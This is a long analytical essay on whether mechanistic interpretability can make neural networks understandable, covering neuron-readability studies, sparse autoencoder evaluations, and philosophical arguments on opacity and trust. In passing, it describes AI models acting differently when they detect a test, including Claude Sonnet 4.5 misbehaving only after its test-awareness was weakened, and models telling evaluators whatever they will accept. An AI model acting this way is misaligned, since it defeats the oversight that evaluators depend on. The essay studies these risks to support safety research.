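In October 2026, Goodfire's Cammarata made a new argument for the ambitious programme. Cammarata argued that researchers gave up too early because they believed networks were tangled, and so trained second networks to untangle them. If most neurons already have one main function, people can study the original network directly and use large numbers of AI agents to run experiments on it. That would remove two of the obstacles on DeepMind's list, superposition and the errors of sparse autoencoders. Self-repair and long chains of reasoning and tool use would remain.

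The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This interest may indicate where money will go, but it doesn't show whether Cammarata's argument is right.

### Concession or success

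Someone who thinks the early warnings demanded verification can treat the two teams' decisions as a concession. Both teams are among the leading groups in the field, and both tried for full understanding, but neither now makes it the main aim. Nanda comes close to conceding this in a passage quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, where he says that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out" and that he sees no realistic world in which interpretability gives the robust guarantees some people want.

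He immediately turns to what the field has already achieved, which is the basis for the opposite reading. According to Rob Wiblin's summary of the interview, recorded in July 2025, picking up 90 percent of a model's concepts 90 percent of the time should help people "muddle through" if they fill the gaps with other techniques. That falls well short of verification. But another imperfect check could help a lot if someone already monitors a model's outputs and limits its access to other systems, as long as the new check tends to fail in different cases from the others.

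Both readings can be right because one concerns whether people can fully understand a large network, and the other concerns whether partial understanding reduces risk. A doctor who cannot guarantee that a patient is free of cancer may still save the patient by finding one tumour. The strict view also assumes that nothing short of near-certainty would be enough, and the teams' decisions are not evidence for that. Amodei's view assumes that partial gains will come fast enough to change the outcome significantly, which two changes of research strategy can't establish either.

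The decisions are also weaker evidence than they first appear that the researchers concede verification is impossible, and they fit Yudkowsky's "too late" better. A team that expected to succeed in fifteen years would still have reason to drop the project if it expected powerful AI in three. DeepMind's researchers want their work to pay off within about ten years and especially value work that pays off in two to five. They write that they cannot rule out achieving more ambitious goals, given time and investment. Lindsey's reasons are mostly about what safety work needs now.

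### When to stop

If every gain in understanding helps, a company can always report progress. It may truthfully say that it understands this year's model better than it understood last year's, even if the new model is dangerous in ways the old one was not. A sliding scale does not by itself include a point at which the company must stop, whereas under the strict view the company at least must not run a system until it has good reason to expect survivors.

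In the discussion of DeepMind's post, one researcher made a related complaint, aimed more at the field of AI safety than at the post itself. The researcher said much of the field had become "marginalist", seeking small reductions in risk and no longer even trying for something that could solve the problem. Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for, the researcher argued, and a rule that work must pay off within ten years might have excluded them. Others replied that most progress comes from marginal improvements, and that many of these together could reduce the risk a great deal even if nothing ever "solves" it. This is a fair defence of the research, but a developer can't use it to judge whether the reductions so far are enough to justify the next model.

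The law can set a threshold for understanding even if understanding varies by degree. Alcohol impairs drivers gradually, and the law still sets a limit, which is somewhat arbitrary but much better than none. For interpretability, a company might have to reach a minimum score at finding planted faults before it releases a model above a certain level of ability. In 2025 Amodei opposed requiring scans by law, at least then, because it was not clear what a law should require. He preferred that companies disclose how they use interpretability before a release, so that the public could compare them.

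Voluntary goals are a weak substitute, because a company that can withdraw a target shortly after its deadline has not bound itself to stop at any point. Anthropic promised to try not to make its goals less ambitious simply because it could not carry them out. When it retired the October goal, it had no new alignment goal to put in its place and said it was still considering which goals would be most effective. Taking that time may well be sensible, since a badly chosen target can waste a lot of effort.

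Another possible reply is that people need less understanding while models are too weak to do great harm. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) broadly agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. Their main reason was the models' limited abilities, and they did not think the company's evidence could confidently rule out misalignment. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal report. If they are right, the margin of safety came mostly from the models' limits, and it will shrink as the models improve unless understanding or other safeguards compensate.

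The remaining way to understand AI in time is to slow its development, and by November 2026 Amodei had moved some way toward this view. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still lists how well people can look inside a model among the things that determine whether they lose control of it. But he now argues that developers must slow down enough to get through the most dangerous period safely, and he wants laws that include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That condition depends on the company's overall judgment, not on a measured level of understanding.

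## The view that complete understanding was the wrong test

Some researchers and philosophers reject complete understanding as a test because hardly anything passes it. Interpretability research has failed by this test, since nobody has a complete account of a large neural network. But nobody has one of the weather or the human body either, so a warning that required one for AI would look unreasonable. These critics argue that a complete account of a network may not be a coherent goal, or that people are often right to trust things they do not fully understand.

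### What a complete list assumes

The proposal to make a network safe by listing and checking its features assumes that everything important in the network is a feature. Lewis Smith, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team writing in a personal capacity, questioned this assumption in *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. Smith thought that considerable evidence supported the weak hypothesis, that networks represent some or many of their features as directions in their activity. The strong hypothesis, that networks represent all or the vast majority of their features this way, seemed to Smith much more speculative. Finding many features that are directions does not show that the rest are too.

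A complete list of directions requires the strong hypothesis, and it requires each direction to have a single meaning that a person can understand in isolation. If a network computes some things in another way, researchers could list every direction, check each one correctly and still miss a mechanism that deceives users.

Even the length of the list of features is uncertain. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes as six separate features. A large enough sparse autoencoder might instead learn nine, one for each combination, such as "red circle" or "blue square". A much larger one could learn a feature for every example in its training data. All of these lists could reproduce the network's activity well, so accuracy alone does not show which is right. The estimate that a large model contains a billion features assumes that a definite number exists.

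Some parts of a computation may also have no meaning outside it. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, which has an exact job but corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. Someone who looked only at which texts activated the counter would struggle to label it.

Smith's most serious doubt comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can know something without storing it anywhere in particular. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, may choose one move over another as a result of a whole search through possible continuations, and the reasons for its choice may not be written down anywhere inside the program. Many animals behave roughly as if they were trying to have as many descendants as possible, though nothing in them represents that goal. If an AI pursued a goal in this way, researchers could search its features for the goal and find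 nothing.

This argument is about what is possible. Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model's weights, and networks do represent many interesting things as directions. But in a later review of *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith wrote that "is wrong" would have been a better title, and that the field had since moved away from the strong view. Smith also stressed a regress: if a network understands a concept by activating a feature for it, someone still has to explain how the feature understands the concept. This is a good objection to treating labels as explanations, but a weaker one against the more modest idea that networks compute with directions, whatever the directions mean. Smith doubts that idea too, but considers it easier to defend.

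### Readable features in random networks

Even if a correct list of features exists, researchers need a way to recognise it. They often have a language model write a description of each feature, then test whether the description helps a model pick out the words that activate the feature. A high score is supposed to mean that the feature is real and the description fits.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried this on networks that had learned nothing. They compared trained Pythia models, which are open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, with versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers and with copies saved before training began. They trained sparse autoencoders on all of them and scored 100 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder. As a control, they also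 ran the trained models with each word replaced by fresh random numbers every time it appeared, so that no feature could respond consistently to a word.

The control scored close to chance, as expected. But the random networks scored much like the trained ones, with overlapping results in the largest model, although they did noticeably worse in the smallest models. One feature from a fully randomised network was most active on "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Its automatic description was nouns for people or entities with authority over something, but the feature was actually responding to the letters "Stark".

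A random network can produce such features because it still turns the same word into similar numbers each time, which is enough for an autoencoder to build a word detector. Heap and colleagues found a difference that the scores did not reflect. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, as expected of more abstract concepts, while features in the random networks stayed tied to one word or a few. They argue that a good average score is not enough to show that sparse autoencoders have learned something from trained models, but they do not claim that the autoencoders learn nothing from them.

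In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used artificial data for which they knew the correct list of features. They generated 3,200 features in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder exactly 3,200 entries to fill. In the more realistic version, where some features were far more common than others, all four autoencoder designs accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the data. However, three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, and the best recovered 43 percent. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. This is bad for safety, because a feature that becomes active only when nobody seems to be checking would probably be rare.

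They then turned to real language models and froze parts of the autoencoders at or near random values, so that those parts could learn little or nothing. The handicapped versions scored nearly as well as the fully trained ones:

| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing the model's activity | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Descriptions that fit the features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting chosen concepts with few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
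| Making targeted changes to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The comparison is a little less damning than it looks. In one of the restricted versions, each direction could still turn up to about 37 degrees from its random start, which left a fair amount of room to move toward a real feature. The other versions also kept some parts that could learn freely.

Both experiments are evidence against trusting a list just because it scores well, but they are weaker evidence that the idea of a complete list is incoherent. The artificial data was built to have a correct list, and one of the four designs recovered 99.9 percent of it when all features were equally common.

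### Many explanations of one small network

A more direct challenge to coherence comes from networks so small that researchers can check every possible explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. People can compute this in several ways, including

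$$(A \lor B) \land \lnot(A \land B) \qquad \text{and} \qquad (A \land \lnot B) \lor (\lnot A \land B).$$

The first checks that at least one input is true and that not both are. The second checks for each of the two acceptable cases. Both procedures always give the same answer, but their intermediate steps differ, so it seems reasonable to ask which one the network uses.

The researchers tested every part of the network as a separate network and found 85 parts that computed the function perfectly. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each of these parts as logical steps, and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per part. That made about 45,500 explanations in all, most of them incompatible with one another. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and searching the network for neurons that behaved like its steps when the researchers altered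 them. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues went from two neurons per hidden layer to five, the median number of explanations of the first kind rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but the reduction levelled off after four functions. Nobody can run an exhaustive search like this on a language model, so the problem may shrink in networks that have much more to do, though the researchers reasonably ask for evidence that it does.

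To test whether a network carries out some algorithm, researchers choose a rule for translating its activations into the algorithm's variables. They then change a variable and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. Most researchers allow only linear translation rules. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved more generally that if researchers allow any rule, then under fairly weak assumptions every network matches every algorithm perfectly.

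They showed this with language models whose weights were still random. The task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. An untrained model cannot do this, yet with a complicated enough translation the models matched an algorithm for the task 100 percent of the time. The match came from the translation, much as someone with a long enough codebook can decode any message from any page of text.

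Allowing only linear translations prevents this, but it would miss anything a network stores in a more complicated form, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. In their experiments, though, simpler translations were enough for a perfect match as training progressed, which suggests that training adds something to the network.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract, and that how well an explanation fits a model is a well-defined question. They also require explanations to be falsifiable, which would exclude unlimited translations, since a method that matches every network to every algorithm can never be wrong. But their case depends on an unproved conjecture, the "Principle of Explanatory Optimism", which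 they think must be true for mechanistic interpretability to succeed.

### Assurance without an inventory

If the critics are right that no complete inventory of a network's parts is possible, even in principle, then such an inventory could not be used to show that an AI is safe. People would still need to know whether it is, just as bridges would still need inspecting if engineers discovered that their inspection method made no sense.

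The early warnings did not ask for an inventory of features. Elhage and colleagues proposed one in 2022, five years after the last of those texts. The argument from incoherence is therefore a good reason to stop judging interpretability by the share of features it has found, but it hardly affects the warnings. It also doesn't undermine the verification standard, because a proof about a network's outputs need not name any features.

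Smith's point about unstored goals makes assurance harder to get. Bostrom and Yudkowsky asked people to verify what a system is trying to do, which would be easier if the goal were stored in one place where researchers could read it. If the goal is spread across the system's habits, they have to study how the whole system behaves, including in situations it has not yet encountered.

Multiple explanations of a network are less of a problem than they seem if each is correct for every input. Both formulas for "exclusive or" give the right answer in all four possible cases, so a person could use either to prove what the network will do. Similarly, two formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions, and engineers use whichever is convenient.

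Explanations are dangerous when they agree only on the inputs that researchers have tried, as the counting and nesting rules did for the networks trained on brackets. With a language model, one explanation might be that it tells the truth and another that it says whatever its evaluators will accept, and both could fit every test so far. Méloux and colleagues suggest that people who don't care about a unique explanation could require only that an explanation predict behaviour or help to control it. This is the same as the predictive standard if the predictions cover new situations, but otherwise it is much weaker.

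### Opacity as not knowing everything

The other argument against complete understanding comes from philosophers who study computer simulations. Paul Humphreys gave their standard definition of epistemic opacity, which *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) quotes and builds on. A process is opaque to a person at time t if that person "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". The relevant elements are, roughly, the steps someone would have to check to justify the result.

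The important word is "all". If $E$ is the set of relevant elements and $K$ is what the person knows at the time, the process is opaque when

$$E \not\subseteq K.$$

Someone who knew every relevant element but one would still face an opaque process. Yudkowsky's 2008 phrase "no idea", taken literally, means something very different, namely that the person knows none of the elements:

$$E \cap K = \varnothing.$$

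A single discovery inside a network is enough to refute Yudkowsky's phrase, but a network remains opaque by Humphreys's definition until we know everything relevant about it. Two people who disagree about whether networks are "still opaque" can therefore both be right if one is using Humphreys's definition and the other Yudkowsky's phrase.

Humphreys's definition also makes opacity relative to a person and a time. Durán and Formanek give the example of someone who understands a computer's circuits and writes a tiny machine-code program that prints a greeting. The program's execution is not opaque to that person, though it would be to almost anyone else. Humphreys calls a process essentially opaque if people could never know all its relevant elements, given the limits of human minds. Most processes in computational science are essentially opaque because nobody could check billions of steps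 in a lifetime. This includes weather simulations, even though people wrote every line of their code.

Opacity in Humphreys's sense does little to distinguish neural networks from computer simulations. If opacity alone made a system untrustworthy, scientists would have to stop trusting most of their simulations.

### Trust based on reliability

Durán and Formanek think scientists can keep trusting opaque computer simulations. They adapt the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Goldman uses the example of an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, it will probably make a good one tomorrow, and the person drinking it does not need to know how the machine works.

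They add a requirement that Goldman did not impose. Scientists must also be able to give reasons for thinking that a simulation is reliable, and Durán and Formanek list four sources of such reasons:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that a program solves its equations correctly. Validation compares the results with measurements of the real world.
- **Robustness analysis.** Scientists build several different models and see whether they agree. In one case, researchers simulated an epidemic in Italy with a model of individual people and compared it with a model of whole populations.
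- **A history of successes and failures** with similar methods.
- **Expert knowledge**, which they consider fairly weak by itself because experts can be idiosyncratic.

Each source must also be reliable, which raises the question of where the chain of reasons ends. Durán and Formanek admit they cannot answer it.

They wrote about simulations but suggested that much of their account extends to other uses of computers if the right methods are available. Some of those methods are weaker for neural networks. Verification in their sense compares a program with a mathematical model that scientists already have, such as the equations for how air moves. Nobody has equations for being honest or helpful, so scientists have no comparable model to check a language model against. Agreement between several AI models is also less reassuring if companies trained them in similar ways, because the models may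 share the same fault. That leaves mostly testing and experience, as with the medicines in Scherer's comparison.

This is a strong argument against the claim that people must never rely on an opaque system. People already apply the same reasoning to AI in ordinary work. A company that has checked thousands of a model's translations has good reason to expect the next one to be accurate, even if nobody can explain how the model translates.

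### What a good record covers

The weakness of this view is that a good record may not extend to new situations. Durán and Formanek say that a process reliable in one situation will very probably be reliable in a "similar situation", other things being equal. The early warnings were about situations that might not be similar, such as when an AI had become much more capable than the one people tested. Yudkowsky had made the same point in 2013 with his barrel example.

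Some arithmetic shows how much this can matter. Suppose a system passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure. Statisticians can then say with 95 percent confidence that it fails less than about 0.03 percent of the time, in conditions like those of the tests. Let $r$ be the failure rate in those conditions, $q$ the share of real situations that are unlike them, and $f$ the failure rate in the unfamiliar ones. The overall rate is

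$$(1-q)\,r + q\,f.$$

If only 1 percent of real situations are unfamiliar and the system fails in half of those, it fails at least 0.5 percent of the time, more than 16 times the limit that the tests seemed to establish. More tests on familiar situations would lower $r$ but leave $f$ unknown.

An AI may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Some Volkswagen diesel cars did this, using software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers exposed the problem without having read the software, by measuring emissions on the road, so a better test was enough. It is harder to design such a test for an AI that can work out from its surroundings whether a situation is staged. Some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's misbehaviour, for example, appeared only after researchers weakened its awareness of being tested.

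People can still improve a record of reliability by testing in stranger and more realistic conditions. But they also need to judge which new situations are similar to the old ones, and understanding the system helps them do that. An engineer who has tested a bridge with heavy red lorries knows that it will hold equally heavy blue ones, because the load depends on weight, not colour. Without any idea of how the bridge works, the engineer could not tell which difference was important. For an AI, the comparable knowledge might be what determines whether it tells the truth. That is much less than a complete account of the network, but more than a list of past successes provides.

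### The case for studying networks from the top down

Some critics accept that people need to look inside networks but think researchers have looked at the wrong level. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that a network is a complex system, like the weather or a brain, whose behaviour emerges from a huge number of weak interactions. Meteorologists do not forecast rain by tracing every molecule of air, and psychologists rarely explain a decision by tracing individual neurons.

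They also argue that the aim of mechanistic interpretability is contradictory. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, but an explanation has to be short enough for a person to grasp. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could presumably replace the model with something far smaller. A short explanation must therefore leave things out, and these will tend to be the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

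Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's record. A 2020 study of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network, found that the maps barely changed when researchers randomised some of the network's layers. In 2021, researchers thought they had found what one neuron in the language model BERT responded to, but the pattern disappeared when they tried a different set of texts. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months tracing how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla did one task, and their explanation worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" and that the field should get fewer resources.

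They prefer representation engineering, which involves finding patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthening or suppressing them. They report that it has made models more honest and harder to attack, though they write "we" when describing this work, so they are partly arguing for their own method. The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 supports them to some extent, because researchers exposed the misbehaviour with a single direction, without needing to trace a circuit.

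The argument about length has two weaknesses. Engineers already use computers to check long proofs about processor designs, so an explanation does not have to be short enough for a person to hold in mind if a computer can check it. And people who want to know whether a model is planning to deceive them need an answer to that one question, not a summary of everything the model knows. That answer could be short, even though it would not allow anyone to rebuild the model.

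The comparison with the weather also leaves out how forecasters came to be trusted. They check their forecasts against the actual weather every day, and they have been wrong many thousands of times without causing a global catastrophe. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's worry about the first critical try would say that people will not get this kind of practice with the AI that matters most.

The point about unusual cases applies to representation engineering too. A single direction for honesty describes a model even more briefly than a circuit does. It may work on thousands of ordinary statements and fail when the model has a strong reason to lie, so a developer who relied on it would need evidence about that specific case.

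## How much of a network has been read

People often quote figures for how close researchers have come to completely understanding neural networks. In October 2026 one interpretability researcher estimated that about 90 percent of the neurons in a large language model have a single main job that people can describe. Another wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models. These figures may not conflict, because the first is a share of neurons and the second is a share of a model's inner workings.

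Coverage is the share of a network's parts, or of its behaviour, that an explanation accounts for. These two shares can differ widely. Similarly, a teacher could honestly report any of three results for an English learner who knows the thousand most common words: the learner recognises roughly three-quarters of the words on a newspaper page, knows less than 1 percent of the words in a large dictionary, and can read hardly any long sentence from beginning to end.

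### Very small networks

Researchers have come closest to fully explaining a network when it does only one simple task. In 2024, Gross and colleagues wrote proofs about small networks that pick the largest of several numbers, and these also give a way to measure how much an explanation leaves out.

Someone can prove how accurate such a network is without understanding how it works, by running it on every possible input. For a list of four numbers between 0 and 63, that takes $64^4$ runs, or about 16.8 million, and each extra number in the list multiplies the work by 64. Understanding the network can reduce this work. The network gives most of its attention to the largest number and copies that number to the output, so someone who knows this can check the two steps separately and assume the worst possible interference from the other numbers. If checking combinations of three numbers at a time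 is enough, there are only about 262,000 to check.

The proof assumes worst-case interference, but real interference is usually milder, so the proof guarantees less accuracy than the network has. If a proof guarantees 95 percent for a network that is right 99.9 percent of the time, the explanation behind it does not account for about 5 percentage points. Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of writing the proof across 151 trained networks, which let them see how much each shortcut lowered the guaranteed accuracy.

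In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that looks for mathematical explanations of how networks behave, published a set of networks with fewer than 1,500 weights each and challenged other researchers to explain them. One network, with 432 weights, takes in ten numbers, one after another, and outputs the position of the second largest. ARC wanted an explanation good enough to estimate the network's accuracy from its weights as precisely as test runs using the same amount of computing would. ARC had fairly full explanations of versions with 10 and 32 weights, but only a partial one of the 432-weight version.

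A language model with 32 billion weights has about 75 million times as many. The comparison is less discouraging than it looks, because ARC's standard is far stricter than the one most interpretability researchers use. Finding that certain units keep track of the largest number so far would be a partial insight, but it would not pass ARC's test.

### Scores for sparse autoencoders

Nobody could attempt anything so complete with a large model. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders and measured how well these reproduced a model's activity. To score an autoencoder, they replace the activity at one layer with the autoencoder's copy and run the rest of the model on it. They then measure how much this increases the loss, which is the model's error in predicting the next token (a word or part of a word).

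Many papers reported a score called "loss recovered". If $L$ is the model's normal loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ its loss with the autoencoder's copy, and $L_0$ its loss when researchers set the layer's activity to zero, then

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_0 - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_0 - L}.$$

Setting a whole layer to zero can badly damage a model's predictions, so the resulting loss, $L_0$, is very high and almost any reconstruction of the layer looks good by comparison. If the normal loss is 2.0, the loss with the autoencoder is 2.3 and $L_0$ is 12, the autoencoder has recovered 97 percent of the loss. That figure could be mistaken for the share of the model that the autoencoder has captured.

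Another way to measure the damage is by how much compute it would take to train an equally capable model from scratch. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the original's compute. Studying circuits would require inserting several autoencoders at once, which could do more damage.

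The two scores can differ enormously for the same autoencoder. As an illustration, suppose that loss falls with training compute $C$ along the curve

$$L(C) = 1.7 + k\,C^{-0.15},$$

which is roughly the shape that researchers have fitted to language models. A model with a loss of 2.0 is 0.3 above the floor of 1.7, and one with a loss of 2.3 is 0.6 above it. Doubling that distance takes a cut in compute by a factor of $2^{1/0.15}$, or about 100. The autoencoder that scored 97 percent by the first method has left a model worth 1 percent of the original's compute by the second. Near the floor, small improvements in loss are very expensive, which is why Bushnaq considered a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0.

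Leo Gao replied that loss recovered "gives misleadingly big numbers". Neel Nanda also accepted the point but noted that the right curve for a given model is hard to find, so the conversion to compute is uncertain.

Neither score measures the share of a model's features that an autoencoder has found. As Bushnaq pointed out, an autoencoder that captured only half of the features, or even a tenth, might raise the loss by only a small fraction of a unit. The compute score can also understate what researchers know. A model trained with a hundredth of the compute may still write grammatical sentences and know many facts, but it probably lacks the abilities that the rest of the training produced, and people worried about advanced AI care most about those abilities.

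### One answer at a time

In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers instead estimated the share of a model's answers they could explain. They used circuit tracing, which replaces parts of a model with a more readable substitute and then maps which features influenced which others between the prompt and the answer. They judged that these maps gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they had tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model.

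This does not mean they could explain a quarter of what the model does, because they had chosen the prompts themselves and even a satisfying map showed only a fraction of the computation behind the answer. Reading a map could take a few hours for a prompt of a few dozen words. An agent that spends a day on a programming task may produce hundreds of thousands of tokens, each with its own computation.

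### The argument that neurons were readable all along

In 2023, the evidence looked strong that neurons were too tangled to study directly. Anthropic researchers rated neurons in a small language model on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron scored zero, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project started by Nick Cammarata found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its loosest measure.

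In his October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field, himself included, misread the evidence. The most famous tangled neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it was responding to a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest that summarised MIT Technology Review's article on the essay. In 2019, he and Chris Olah had also found a circuit where a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car in a little-used combination of neurons that later neurons would read back. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

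Cammarata's more direct evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1, the image network in which he and others had studied these puzzles. Hardly any neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. He kept the size and training data the same but added design improvements that engineers have since adopted for other reasons, and 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for particular cars. This counts against the idea that networks combine unrelated things in one neuron when they run out of room, since the smallest versions should then have done so most.

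This is good evidence about that network, but it does not overturn Elhage and colleagues' experiment, in which a network stored five features in two dimensions. The experiment's artificial features had nothing in common, so the network could not merge them into a broader category. Photographs contain many things that resemble one another, and a network can save space by grouping them.

For language models, Cammarata reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights. He counts the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity separately and calls each side a pole. Roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and about 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. He explains that many apparent oddities grew from a single origin during training. For example, one neuron detected the letters "iy" early in training, then "diy",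 and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

The 90 percent figure depends heavily on what counts as one job for a neuron. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines of the period, so an auditor who includes weak activity will list more related subjects. Cammarata says about 97 percent of cases are not arbitrary mixtures when he looks more closely at strong activity, but these samples are small. He warns against treating any single score as precise, and kept one in the essay only because early readers felt lost without it.

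The rise from 1.7 percent to 90 percent is therefore a poor measure of progress, because the models, the tools and the test all changed between 2023 and 2026. The 2023 project tested whether an automatic description fitted a neuron, whereas the 2026 audit tested whether the things a neuron responds to belong together. A neuron could pass the second test and fail the first if the things it responds to were related in a way that the description missed.

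Other researchers had reached part of the conclusion before Goodfire, Cammarata's employer, published anything. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that neurons describe a language model's activity as sparsely as the features of a sparse autoencoder do. It also presented a method for tracing circuits through the neurons. Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author, had questioned Yudkowsky about statistical guarantees in 2013.

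### Goodfire's tests

In Goodfire's technical paper, which followed on 10 November, Tigges and colleagues set out three ways neurons could have failed as units of study. Single neurons might rarely do anything identifiable, each might respond strongly to inputs too varied for a short description, or the descriptions might be too vague to predict anything. They tested all three on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that has many groups of neurons, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them.

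Researchers began by switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in the chosen experts every time the model ran, and the loss rose by only 2.9 percent. Most of a neuron's influence comes when its activity is in the top or bottom 3 percent of its range, so researchers can ignore most of the weak activity without missing much.

A 2.9 percent rise is modest, but on the illustrative curve above, a rise from 2.0 to 2.058 makes a model perform only as well as one trained with about a third of the compute. Also, the test only requires researchers to identify which activity matters, so they could pass it without being able to describe a single neuron.

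The second test involved tracing what drives each neuron and what later parts of the model do with its output, then grouping the results into distinct roles. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the others. Some had a mix of roles with none dominant. One neuron concerned with Colorado had a rare second role involving tornadoes. That role is harmless, but a dangerous behaviour could escape notice in the same way.

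In the third test, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a short description of each. A judge model given only the description could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Tigges and colleagues also switched a neuron off and replaced its activity with a simulation based on the description. In the range where the neuron is highly active, this repaired 73 percent of the damage that any such simulation could have repaired. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which is hard to do with a description that only fits old examples.

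The 95 percent is easy to overrate, because most neurons are quiet most of the time. Suppose that a neuron fires strongly in 100 of 100,000 passages, and that the judge is right 95 percent of the time about passages of either kind. The judge will correctly pick out 95 of the 100, but also 4,995 of the 99,900 in which the neuron stays quiet, so about 98 percent of the passages it picks will be wrong. The description may still be good, but using it to watch for a rare event would require much higher accuracy.

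### What a neuron adds

A neuron's readability also depends on whether researchers look at the inputs that activate it or at its effect on the model. Shone and Dunlap looked at neurons' effects on the model in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme published on 23 November 2026.

One example is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. It is active when the text concerns either a password-cracking program called John the Ripper or the author of the Gospel of John. In both cases it makes the model more likely to output the word "John", but someone who looked only at those texts would probably think the neuron mixes unrelated concepts. An automatic description of when the neuron activates did not mention the name.

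Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This does not mean that 99 percent of neurons have one meaning, since a neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model, so researchers do not have to work out a new way to interpret outputs for every layer.

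Facts turned out to be spread out but still readable. It usually took changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to that fact. This answers the worry that a fact spread over many neurons must be unintelligible. It also means that a description of one neuron will rarely explain how the model knows something. (They test neurons on safety tasks in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*.)

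### A smaller share of a larger number

Goodfire's figures for weak activity came from one model. To see what happens as models grow, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. It capped the rise in loss at Goodfire's 2.9 percent and measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token.

In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. By that measure larger models are cleaner. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose about twentyfold. The number rose in all four families of dense models, which do not divide their neurons among experts:

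| Family | Range of sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
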